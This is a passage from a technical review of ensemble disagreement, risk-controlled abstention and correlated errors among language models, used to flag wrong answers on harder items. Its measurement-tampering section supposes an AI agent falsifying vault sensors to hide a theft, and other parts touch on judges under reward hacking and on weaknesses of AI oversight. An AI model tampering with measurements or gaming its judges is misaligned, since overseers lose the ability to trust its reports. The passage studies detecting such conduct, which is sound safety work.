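Five members can average at least 0.99 confidence in an answer only if each gives it at least 0.95, because their shortfalls from 1 can total at most 0.05. Ambiguous items rarely meet this condition. Ding and colleagues prove that an ambiguous item's chance of reaching an average confidence of t is at most a constant times (1 − t)⁵. Halving 1 − t therefore divides this limit by 32, but only halves the number of definite items above the threshold, because the members give identical probabilities on those items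 and averaging them changes nothing.

As the threshold rises, the share of accepted answers that are for ambiguous items approaches zero for the ensemble but not for a single network. The ensemble therefore has a lower selective risk at every coverage below some level. The proof doesn't establish that this level is high, but in the main experiments the ensemble did better at every coverage on five of the six datasets, and at most coverages on the sixth, a small set of sentence pairs.

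The proof and experiments concern items from the same source as the training data. They explain why disputed items move down the ranking, but the risk at the top is still the risk on definite items, and averaging does not change it. The assumption that ambiguous items are riskier may not hold on hard items, because when most networks follow a misleading cue, disagreement may mean that at least some members are not following it.

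### Certifying a threshold

Statisticians have developed ways to choose a threshold with a guarantee about future errors. One is *conformal risk control*. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes it as choosing a setting on labelled calibration data so that

expected loss on a new item ≤ α

The loss must change in only one direction as the setting changes, but selective risk doesn't always do so. With the six solutions at the beginning, the strictest rule had a higher risk than the one before it.

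*Learn-then-Test*, the method that Saeed and colleagues use, can control selective risk directly. They order candidate thresholds from strict to permissive. For each one, they calculate an upper confidence limit on selective risk, using labelled items that they did not use to choose the candidates. They stop at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the target and use the last one that passed.

On the 1,000 easy items, with a target of 5% and 95% confidence, requiring unanimity gives an upper limit of 3.0% and passes. Allowing one dissenter gives 4.2% and also passes, but allowing two gives nearly 6% and fails. The system would therefore allow one dissenter, which gives 96% coverage on the easy items. On the hard items, the same certified threshold would give 82% coverage and a selective risk of 29.3%.

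The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping calibration items with new ones wouldn't change the joint probabilities. A random sample of school solutions is exchangeable with other school solutions from the same source, but not with research solutions. Mixing in a few hard items doesn't solve this, because the guarantee then covers only the average over the mixture. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that a separate threshold for each group gives a guarantee for each group, but that the guarantee becomes uninformative when a group has few labels. Hard items usually have few labels.

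If some school solutions resemble research solutions, the team can also give them more weight during calibration, in proportion to how much more common such solutions are among the new items. This reweighting restores the guarantee under *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. It can't work for research solutions that have no school-level counterparts to reweight.

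Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, aim to certify a minimum coverage as well as a limit on selective risk, because a system can meet the risk limit by abstaining on almost everything. This takes labelled items from the old source to estimate the risk and unlabelled new items to estimate the coverage. The number of labels needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the margin between these requirements and what the system can achieve, so halving the margin takes about four times as many labels. They also prove that if only a maximum for the correct weights is known, no amount of data is enough in general. When they applied their method to a change from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news, it certified no threshold.

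One version of Saeed and colleagues' system also never exceeded its 5% target on shifted data, mainly because it abstained on almost everything, answering 0% of items with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one.

A few trustworthy labels on hard items can be more useful than many on easy ones. In the invented example, 20 labels for randomly chosen unanimous hard items would almost certainly reveal the problem. With a true selective risk of 25%, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is 0.3%. Showing that the risk is low takes more labels. Even if the checkers make no mistakes in the sample, the team needs 59 labels to conclude with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5%, and 149 to conclude that it is below 2%.

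Adding old labels may not greatly reduce the number of new labels needed. In the tests that moved thresholds from MMLU to ARC, a Llama model did better with old and new labels combined than with old labels alone, but no better than with the same number of new labels alone.

### An alarm for a whole batch

A team without labels for hard items can at least watch for changes in its items, most simply by counting disputes. In the example, 10% of easy items and 40% of hard ones are disputed. An alarm triggered by 11 or more disputes in a batch of 50 would go off for about 1% of easy batches and more than 99% of hard ones. But ordinary networks don't always disagree this much more on unfamiliar items, as the networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons showed.

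Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, make the alarm more sensitive by training new classifiers to disagree with the deployed model. In their method, the Detectron, each classifier is trained to fit the training labels and to give different answers from the deployed model on the new batch. The second goal has a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new items. With 50 new items, disagreeing on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than fitting one more training item. The classifier should therefore sacrifice accuracy on the training data as rarely as possible to disagree more. This weight needs no tuning, unlike D-BAT's.

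Each further classifier focuses on the new items where no earlier one has disagreed with the original model. The Detectron then counts the items where at least one classifier disagrees, and repeats the procedure on fresh batches of familiar items for comparison. If the count for the new batch is higher than the counts for 95% of the familiar batches, the Detectron reports a change in the data. The reasoning resembles Rosenfeld and Garg's use of a critic, but the Detectron tests for a change in the data and does not bound the error rate.

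Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, reports a test on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of pictures that closely resembles CIFAR-10. With ensembles of five classifiers, 100 familiar batches for comparison and only 50 new pictures, the test flagged a shift 83% of the time. If training continues for too long, the classifiers learn to disagree on nearly everything, familiar or not, and the comparison becomes useless.

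Some changes to the inputs barely affect a model's accuracy. In Ginsberg's example, a simple network stayed almost 100% accurate on images of handwritten digits after their corners were blacked out. The Detectron is meant to ignore such changes, since classifiers that have learned to disregard the corners can't easily use them to disagree. But its formal proof only shows that a large enough difference in disagreement implies a change in the inputs, not that the model's answers have become worse.

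The alarm would add little for a team that knowingly moves from school proofs to research proofs. It would be more useful if users gradually submitted harder problems without telling anyone. Even then, it wouldn't identify which answers in an unfamiliar batch are wrong. When Saeed and colleagues predicted errors using only an item's distance from familiar data, the AUROC was 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. Applying a stricter threshold to unfamiliar items also made little difference to how often the system exceeded its target.

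The Detectron's classifiers can also score individual items, since the system can abstain whenever any of them disagrees with the deployed model. Ginsberg found that accuracy on the remaining images rose as the ensemble grew, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. But to reach perfect accuracy, the system had to reject a much larger share of the unfamiliar CIFAR-10.1 images than of the CIFAR-10 images.

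## Tests of ensembles on items beyond their training labels

A direct test of the safeguard would train an ensemble on easy labels only, run it on harder items with known answers, and check whether members disagree more on harder items and whether that disagreement identifies the errors. No published experiment appears to do all of this. The closest ones either score the ensemble's combined answer instead of the disagreement among its members, or use test items that are unfamiliar but not clearly harder.

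### Claims with no right answer

Canavan and colleagues worked with linear probes, simple formulas that turn a language model's internal activations into a truth score for a claim. They trained one probe on labeled, very easy claims about which of two numbers is larger. They trained others without labels, using methods such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe that gives confident and opposite scores to two versions of a claim, one marked true and the other false. The ensembles combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions in the activations or principal components, the directions along which the paired versions differ most.

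The researchers weighted the probes in two ways. The first used the easy labels to give more weight to probes with a higher AUROC on the number claims. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 counted about seven times as much as one at chance, and a probe with 0.9 about 55 times as much. The second used no labels, but added the probes one by one and reversed the scores of any probe that agreed with the ensemble so far on half or fewer of the training claims.

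The test mixed solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems with political claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a basic liberty. A good method would give right solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and political claims scores in the middle. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues defined

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

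where Var(G) and μ_G are the variance and mean of the scores on the mathematics, and Var(P) and μ_P are those on the political claims. The denominator is the variance of all the scores when both kinds of claim are equally common. In the invented cases below, half of the solutions score +1 and half score −1.

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
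| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| All +2 | 33% |

With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC of more than 0.8. But every unsupervised or easy-trained method, including the ensembles, had a relative confidence below 60%. If mathematical and political claims have the same average score, this means the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones. A team that abstained on scores near the middle would therefore have answered many questions that have no factual answer.

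*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that some unsupervised methods learned to tell mathematics from politics. Another method, which repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier labels, ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with true labels for the mathematics and a target of one half for the political claims did well, so the activations contained the necessary information. The researchers acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political claims is unrealistic and that the large difference between them caused some of the failures.

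This experiment bears on the difficulty link if a question without an answer counts as an extreme case of a hard one. It can't test the error link, because no verdict on the political claims is right or wrong. It also measures confidence in the weighted sum of the probes' scores, which can hide disagreement. Scores of +4, −1 and −1 add up to +2, as do scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, but the probes are unanimous only in the second case. The ensemble's members also aren't hypotheses in the sense used here, because the random directions and principal components don't have to fit the easy labels.

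### When a misleading feature stands out

Canavan and colleagues also tested claims with a feature that is easier for a model to detect than their truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to each grade-school problem and asked which was correct. When they added to the prompt that a professor agreed with one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense had an effect of less than two points.

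Some real datasets contain such features. LIAR labels political statements separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, the answers of every method except the ensembles of principal components matched political leaning better than correctness. On comments from a news site, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. The answers of every method except the one that reuses its own labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Ensembles therefore helped with political leaning but not with toxicity.

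Looking at the individual probes might have helped more. Suppose 200 of 256 equally weighted probes follow political leaning and the other 56 follow factual correctness. When the two features point to different answers, the sum follows political leaning, but 34% of the pairs of probes disagree. A team that measured disagreement could abstain on such statements. Canavan and colleagues did not report how their probes split, but others could check using the code and data they released.

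The label-free weighting could make this signal harder to interpret. Correctness and political leaning are uncorrelated in LIAR, so a probe that tracks correctness should agree about half the time with an ensemble that tracks leaning. Chance would then largely determine whether the method reverses that probe.

The one notable success of the single probe trained on number claims was distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 using activations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was only 0.67, so how well the probe generalized from the same easy labels depended heavily on the model.

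### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on a task with two clear rival rules. Suppose several sensors monitor a vault, and a classifier has to decide whether a diamond is still inside. In trusted cases the sensors are always right, so their readings can serve as labels. Untrusted cases are harder, and an AI agent may have tampered with the sensors to hide a theft. "The diamond is there" and "all the sensors report the diamond" both fit the trusted cases perfectly. They differ only on *fake positives*, where every sensor reports a diamond that is gone.

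The researchers trained two heads on each of two benchmarks, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, using labels from the trusted cases and treating the untrusted cases as unlabelled target items. About 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives, which matched the bound of 0.1 they chose for ACE. Because the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, the rules can disagree in only one direction, and ACE rewarded only that kind of disagreement. The researchers could also tell which head to use, because the intended rule gives the negative verdict whenever the two rules disagree. Few teams would know this much about their rival rules, although the final-answer and every-step rules for proofs have a similar structure.

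On both Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, the best method for telling real positives from fake ones looked for evidence of tampering in the separate measurements, which ACE and DivDis did not use. Its AUROC was 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE did worse than the best method but much better than the baselines. DivDis beat the baselines on both benchmarks but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories. Daniels and colleagues suggest that their approach could be useful against an agent capable enough to leave no traces of failed attempts.

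This experiment comes closest of those here to testing whether disagreement predicts error on harder items. If one head has learned to rely on the sensors, the cases where the two heads disagree should be the ones that head gets wrong. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and the weight of the disagreement loss without labels from the untrusted cases, as a team would have to in real use. They did not report coverage or selective risk, or whether disagreement rose with difficulty within the untrusted cases.

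The AUROC also comes from a test set with equal numbers of real and fake positives, which may make the detector look more practical than it is. An AUROC of about 0.96 is compatible with a threshold that flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the real positives. In a balanced set, nine out of ten flags would then be correct. But if only 100 of 1,000 positives are fake, the same threshold flags 90 fakes and 90 real positives, so half of the cases sent to a reviewer would be real positives.

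### Diagnosing more severe disease

An older medical benchmark separates the two links more clearly. Experts grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced). In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect disease of grade 2 or above, using only images of grades 0 to 2. They then tested the networks on 3,524 images of grades 3 and 4.

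These images go beyond the training labels, but they may not be harder in every respect. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease, although some, such as bleeding inside the eye, appear only in advanced cases. The researchers used the entropy of the average prediction to decide which images to refer to an expert, so disagreement was only one part of the score.

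The table compares four of their methods. Dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off. The deep ensemble and the radial ensemble each combine three networks, and each network in the radial ensemble learns a range of values for every weight. The first column gives the AUROC for ranking severe images as more uncertain than milder ones. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the share of errors on severe images that fall in the more uncertain half.

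| Method | Severe ranked as more uncertain | Accuracy on severe images | Accuracy after referring half | Share of errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.44 | 74.4% | 93.2% | 87% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.57 | 74.5% | 89.8% | 80% |
| Dropout | 0.35 | 86.4% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Radial ensemble | 0.80 | 54.4% | 58.0% | 54% |

Dropout's uncertainty tended to be lower on severe images than on milder ones, but among the severe images, nearly all of its errors were in the more uncertain half. The radial ensemble was the best of the four methods at flagging severe images as unusual, but referring the most uncertain half of them caught barely more errors than referring a random half would have. Choosing a method by how well it flagged unfamiliar images would therefore have meant choosing the worst one for abstaining.

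After referral, the deep ensemble was slightly less accurate than the single network, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Every severe image has the same correct answer, so a network that reported disease in every image would be 100% accurate on this set. The result therefore partly reflects how readily each method gives a positive diagnosis.

A second task in the same benchmark kept the full range of grades, with training images from the United States and test images from India taken with different equipment. The deep ensemble's accuracy on the Indian images was 87.5% without referral. Accuracy on the remaining images rose to 92.4% when the ensemble referred the half it was most uncertain about, but fell to 90.1% when it referred 70%. On American images, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 97.2% and then 97.9% at the same referral rates. After referring 70% of the Indian images,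 the ensemble was still more accurate than the single network, which scored 85.4%.

### Ensembles built on one language model

A shared pretrained base is a potential problem for ensembles of language models. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) studied ensembles of *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two texts, in this case summaries, people will prefer. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer and trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

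People often disagree about which summary is better, so a prediction that contradicts one person's choice isn't necessarily a mistake. To avoid this problem, Gleave and Irving first trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. If this model gave a summary a 50% chance of being preferred to another, an ensemble would be right to predict 50% and wrong to predict 90%. They then trained ensembles on fewer comparisons, labelled by this model, and compared the variance among each ensemble's members with the ensemble's distance from the first model's probabilities.

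The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the best result. Even with 42 members, variance explained only about 13% of the differences in error, although the averaged predictions were well calibrated.

Gleave and Irving also used variance to choose which comparisons people should label. Each time, they picked the comparison with the highest ensemble variance out of 16 random ones, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. That would fit the very low disagreement among Rubinstein and colleagues' classifiers with a frozen base. Gleave and Irving suggest training several smaller language models from scratch, or perhaps using thousands of members.

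The study tests whether ensemble disagreement is linked to error, but not whether it is linked to difficulty. Most of its test items were summaries of the same kind of Reddit posts as in training. A set of news summaries served as unfamiliar data, but the researchers didn't sort any of the items by difficulty. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not apply to current models.

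### Comparing an ensemble with one larger model

Even when disagreement rises on unfamiliar items, a single model's own doubt may rise just as much. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with a measure of uncertainty that splits exactly into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members

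The uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. In the earlier example, five checkers gave a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. These average 0.6, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.480. Of this, 0.344 is the average of the checkers' individual uncertainties and 0.136 is the variance across checkers. The variance is twice the earlier figure of 0.068 because it adds the variances for both labels.

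Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested them on familiar images and several kinds of unfamiliar ones. Variance was generally higher on the unfamiliar images, as the difficulty link predicts. But it was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar images when the members' average uncertainty was equal. Disagreement rose because each network became less sure, so it gave little evidence that the images were unfamiliar beyond what the networks' own uncertainty already gave.

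They also examined what variance measures. The *Brier score* is the squared distance between a prediction's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. For any item,

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the members − variance

If the solution above is valid, the ensemble's score is 0.456 − 0.136 = 0.320. If it is flawed, the score is 0.856 − 0.136 = 0.720. Averaging improves the score by 0.136 in both cases, even though the majority verdict is right only in the first. Variance therefore shows how much averaging helps on an item, but not whether the averaged answer is right.

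Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had nearly the same Brier score. The two brought similar improvements over a single small network on the same items, with an item-by-item correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the less familiar CIFAR-10.1. Ensembles also did no better on unfamiliar images than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar ones, even when the ensemble members had different architectures.

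This is strong evidence against assuming that an ordinary ensemble gives a kind of warning that one good model can't. It does not settle the link between disagreement and error, because the researchers didn't test whether variance helps rank right and wrong answers on hard items once a single model's confidence is known. They also didn't study ensembles trained to disagree. If every ordinary network learns to classify Waterbirds-CC images by the background, a larger one may do so with great confidence, and a head forced to use the bird instead could provide information that the larger network's confidence doesn't.

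*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) gives another reason to use several networks. It compares the risk-coverage curves of 50 separately trained classifiers and finds that they vary considerably, especially at low coverage. A team that relies on one network's confidence could get an unlucky training run, which would matter most when the team abstains most often.

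### Learning about doubt from easy questions

A more recent experiment also uses only easy labels but replaces the ensemble with a single probe. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) starts from the problem that a model rarely makes mistakes on easy questions. A probe trained to predict whether the model's answers are right therefore has few wrong answers to learn from and can be overconfident on hard questions.

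To solve this problem, the researchers temporarily make the model worse at the easy questions. One method adds random noise to the model's attention layers. The other, called unlearning, trains a copy of the model to do badly on a set of science questions. The researchers train the probe to recognize doubt in the altered model's activations, then apply it to the original model. The labelled data were about 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions, on which all three tested models scored above 90%. The hard questions came from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

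Probes trained this way were notably better calibrated on the hard questions than probes trained on the unaltered model, and they lost little on easy ones. Hager and colleagues also choose the amount of noise or unlearning without hard labels, by picking the setting that makes the probe's confidence vary most across the easy questions. That variation correlated well with performance on the hard ones. The method is a serious competitor to ensembles when only easy questions have labels. But the altered model's mistakes are artificial, and a probe trained on them may not recognize an error that comes from confidently following the wrong rule.

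Other recent work on ensembles addresses only part of the question. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble on easy questions and tests it on hard ones, but reports accuracy instead of abstention. *DiscoUQ* (2026) predicts errors from disagreement among language-model agents, but their training was not limited to easy items.

### The missing experiment

The materials for a direct test already exist. ProcessBench has expert verdicts on solutions to problems that range from grade school to olympiad level. Researchers could train proof checkers on other labelled solutions to grade-school problems, and hide the expert verdicts on ProcessBench's harder problems until they had fixed every threshold and training setting. They would need base models that had seen as little olympiad mathematics as possible, since a checker that learned about such proofs in pretraining would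 not be limited to easy material.

The comparison should include ensembles whose members differ only in random seed, ensembles whose members have different pretrained bases, and heads trained with ACE or DivDis. It also needs two baselines without an ensemble: the confidence of a single checker, perhaps with a probe like Hager and colleagues', and the confidence of a larger checker that takes as much compute to run as the whole ensemble.

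To test the link between disagreement and difficulty, the researchers would measure disagreement at each level, and rank the solutions both by how hard people find them and by how often other models misjudge them. To test the link between disagreement and error, they would calculate the AUROC for wrong verdicts within each level, so that differences between levels don't inflate it. They would also report coverage and selective risk at the threshold chosen on grade-school solutions, and how often all members of the ensemble make the same mistake.

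The test would need several hundred solutions at each level. If the ensemble misjudges 30 out of 100 solutions, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so it can't be distinguished from chance. With 150 errors in 500 solutions, the margin falls to about 0.06. Showing that an ensemble ranks errors better than a larger model's confidence does could take more solutions, because the two may differ from each other much less than either differs from chance.

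## When different language models agree on a wrong answer

Thousands of language models have answered the same public exam questions, so researchers can measure how often separately built models make the same mistake. This evidence is indirect, because developers trained these models on text of every difficulty, not just on easy items. But the models also come from different companies and differ in size, data and design. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained base on one set of easy labels will probably be less varied, so its members may share even more errors.

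### Two measures of shared error

Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) separates shared mistakes from shared knowledge by looking only at questions that both models get wrong and counting how often they choose the same wrong option. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would match a third of the time.

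Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and correct for accuracy instead:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that they would match if each were right on a random selection of questions and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65%. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.

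The table shows four invented pairs of models, and each model has 80% accuracy. The last column is the selective risk of a system that answers only when the two models agree.

| Questions the models miss | Wrong options they choose | Agreement when both err | Similarity | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Independent | Always the same | 100% | 0.08 | 6% |
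| The same 20% | Random | 33% | 0.62 | 8% |
| The same 20% | Always the same | 100% | 1 | 20% |

Similarity depends mostly on how often the models miss the same questions, which doesn't affect agreement when both err. If a checker has only two possible verdicts, two models that both err must give the same one, so agreement when both err is always 100% and useless, but similarity still works.

### More accurate models share more errors

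Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both missed, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

A regression on Helm results predicts that an average pair of models from different companies will give the same answer on 60% of the questions both miss. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy adds five points, a shared company adds seven and a shared architecture adds eight. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only part of the overlap. Google's text-unicorn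 and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

Agreement on wrong answers may rise with accuracy partly because some answer keys are wrong. Strong models miss few questions, and a larger share of the questions they miss may have wrong answer keys. Two models that both answer such a question correctly would be counted as sharing an error.

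Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 downloadable models released in 2024 or earlier. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The rise was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers used similar instruction data.

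A different architecture may help somewhat. An instruction-tuned Falcon3 model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, had a similarity of 0.07 with a Llama model, compared with 0.17 for a Falcon3 transformer. But Goel and colleagues compared only a few models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they suspect that changing the architecture may not be enough.

They also sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same at every level, with only a slight rise on the hardest questions. This is mildly encouraging for the safeguard, but the chance that a shared answer is wrong can change a lot while similarity stays constant. Two independent models have a similarity of 0 whatever their accuracy. If each is right on 90% of four-option questions, 0.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong, but that share rises to 43% if each is right on only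 40%.

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that three frontier judges from different providers were each right on 91% to 93% of items, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such judges are each wrong on 8% of items, both are wrong on about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second judge would disagree with only four in ten of the first one's errors. Abstaining whenever the two differ would lower the error rate from 8% to about 5%, or to below 1% if their errors were independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that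 judges' scores cannot reveal their shared error without an outside check or further assumptions.

### What extra models add

Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 of them to 15 downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off. They measured errors in powers of ten. If two answers to the same question have errors with a correlation of ρ across questions, averaging N answers is worth as much as averaging

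N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For answers from the same model, ρ was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth 1.10. For answers from different models, ρ was 0.591, so 30 answers were worth 1.65. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/0.591, or 1.69.

Combining five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with asking each model five times. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model. Wrong answer keys explain little of this, because removing the suspect questions changed the average error the models shared by only about 5%.

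The study also shows that disagreement and error can change separately. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, more than quadrupled the spread of answers in four models but changed the error by at most about 1%. In another test, five copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own twice. The spread fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. A team that uses disagreement as a warning should therefore measure it before the models see each other's answers.

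These results are about averaging, though, not abstention. An ensemble that gains little from averaging can still disagree most on the questions it gets wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models ranged from Command R, a 2024 model, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

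The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average score of 0.746, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help because the models get the same questions wrong. Weak models in the panel probably explain part of the gap between the vote and Gemini. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes don't show which one.

The published counts also give a rough estimate of how abstention would have worked. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on five. A system that answered only when the models were unanimous would have answered between 31% and 33% of the questions, and at most 5% of its answers would have been wrong. Gemini was wrong on 9.5% of all the questions. Requiring unanimity would therefore have made the answers more reliable but left about two-thirds of the questions unanswered, and Gemini might have been as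 accurate on the third of the questions it was most confident about.

Some of the hardest questions required a document that the researchers hadn't supplied, or a court ruling newer than the models' training data. Adding another model that lacked the same information wouldn't help answer them.

### High agreement on hard questions

Repeated samples from one model are the least varied kind of ensemble, because every answer comes from the same hypothesis. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025. Students on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and on AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

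Self-consistency was positively correlated with a correct majority answer in all twelve conditions, which varied the model, prompt and question set. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20, for the full GPT-4.1 model on GPQA, to 0.59. The table shows what this means for abstention on GPQA, with the last column calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Share with at least 80% agreement | Error rate on these | Error rate on the rest |
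|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 58% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

Abstaining below 80% agreement would make every model's remaining answers more reliable. It would help GPT-4.1 least, because GPT-4.1 gives the same answer repeatedly on most questions, whether it is right or wrong, and 48% of its high-agreement answers are wrong. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so the 48% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models.

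Some of the agreement comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Shuffling the options between samples would turn some of this false agreement into disagreement.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct a stable preference for a wrong answer. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 40% of the time, a majority of 65 samples is right only about 5% of the time. Bahuguna (2026, *When Self-Consistency Backfires*) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond with two small older models. Voting over 64 samples lowered the expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because a few questions gained a lot. On the questions with the most agreement, the majority answer was right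 only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Zhang and colleagues found that a stable preference on each question accounts for 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities in GPT-4.1 models on GPQA, and nearly all of it in five newer Qwen and Gemma models. Agreement still helped predict whether the majority was right, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85.

Ding also checked whether models from another company make the same confident errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each answered 48 GPQA questions ten times, and 46 of the questions could be compared with GPT-4.1's answers. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them (71%). If their wrong answers had been unrelated, they would have matched on about 38%. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Haiku on ten of the 15 questions both got wrong, and the same as Opus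 on six of 12. The Opus result could be chance.

Each Claude model agreed with GPT-4.1 on between 48% and 63% of the questions. This implies that roughly 34% to 45% of the answers GPT-4.1 shared with Haiku or Sonnet were wrong, as were 21% to 27% of those it shared with Opus. GPT-4.1 alone is wrong on about half of GPQA, so its answers were more reliable when a model from another company agreed, but still far from safe to trust. The sample is small, and some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On one question, all four models chose D, but the key lists B.

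### When a second model helps

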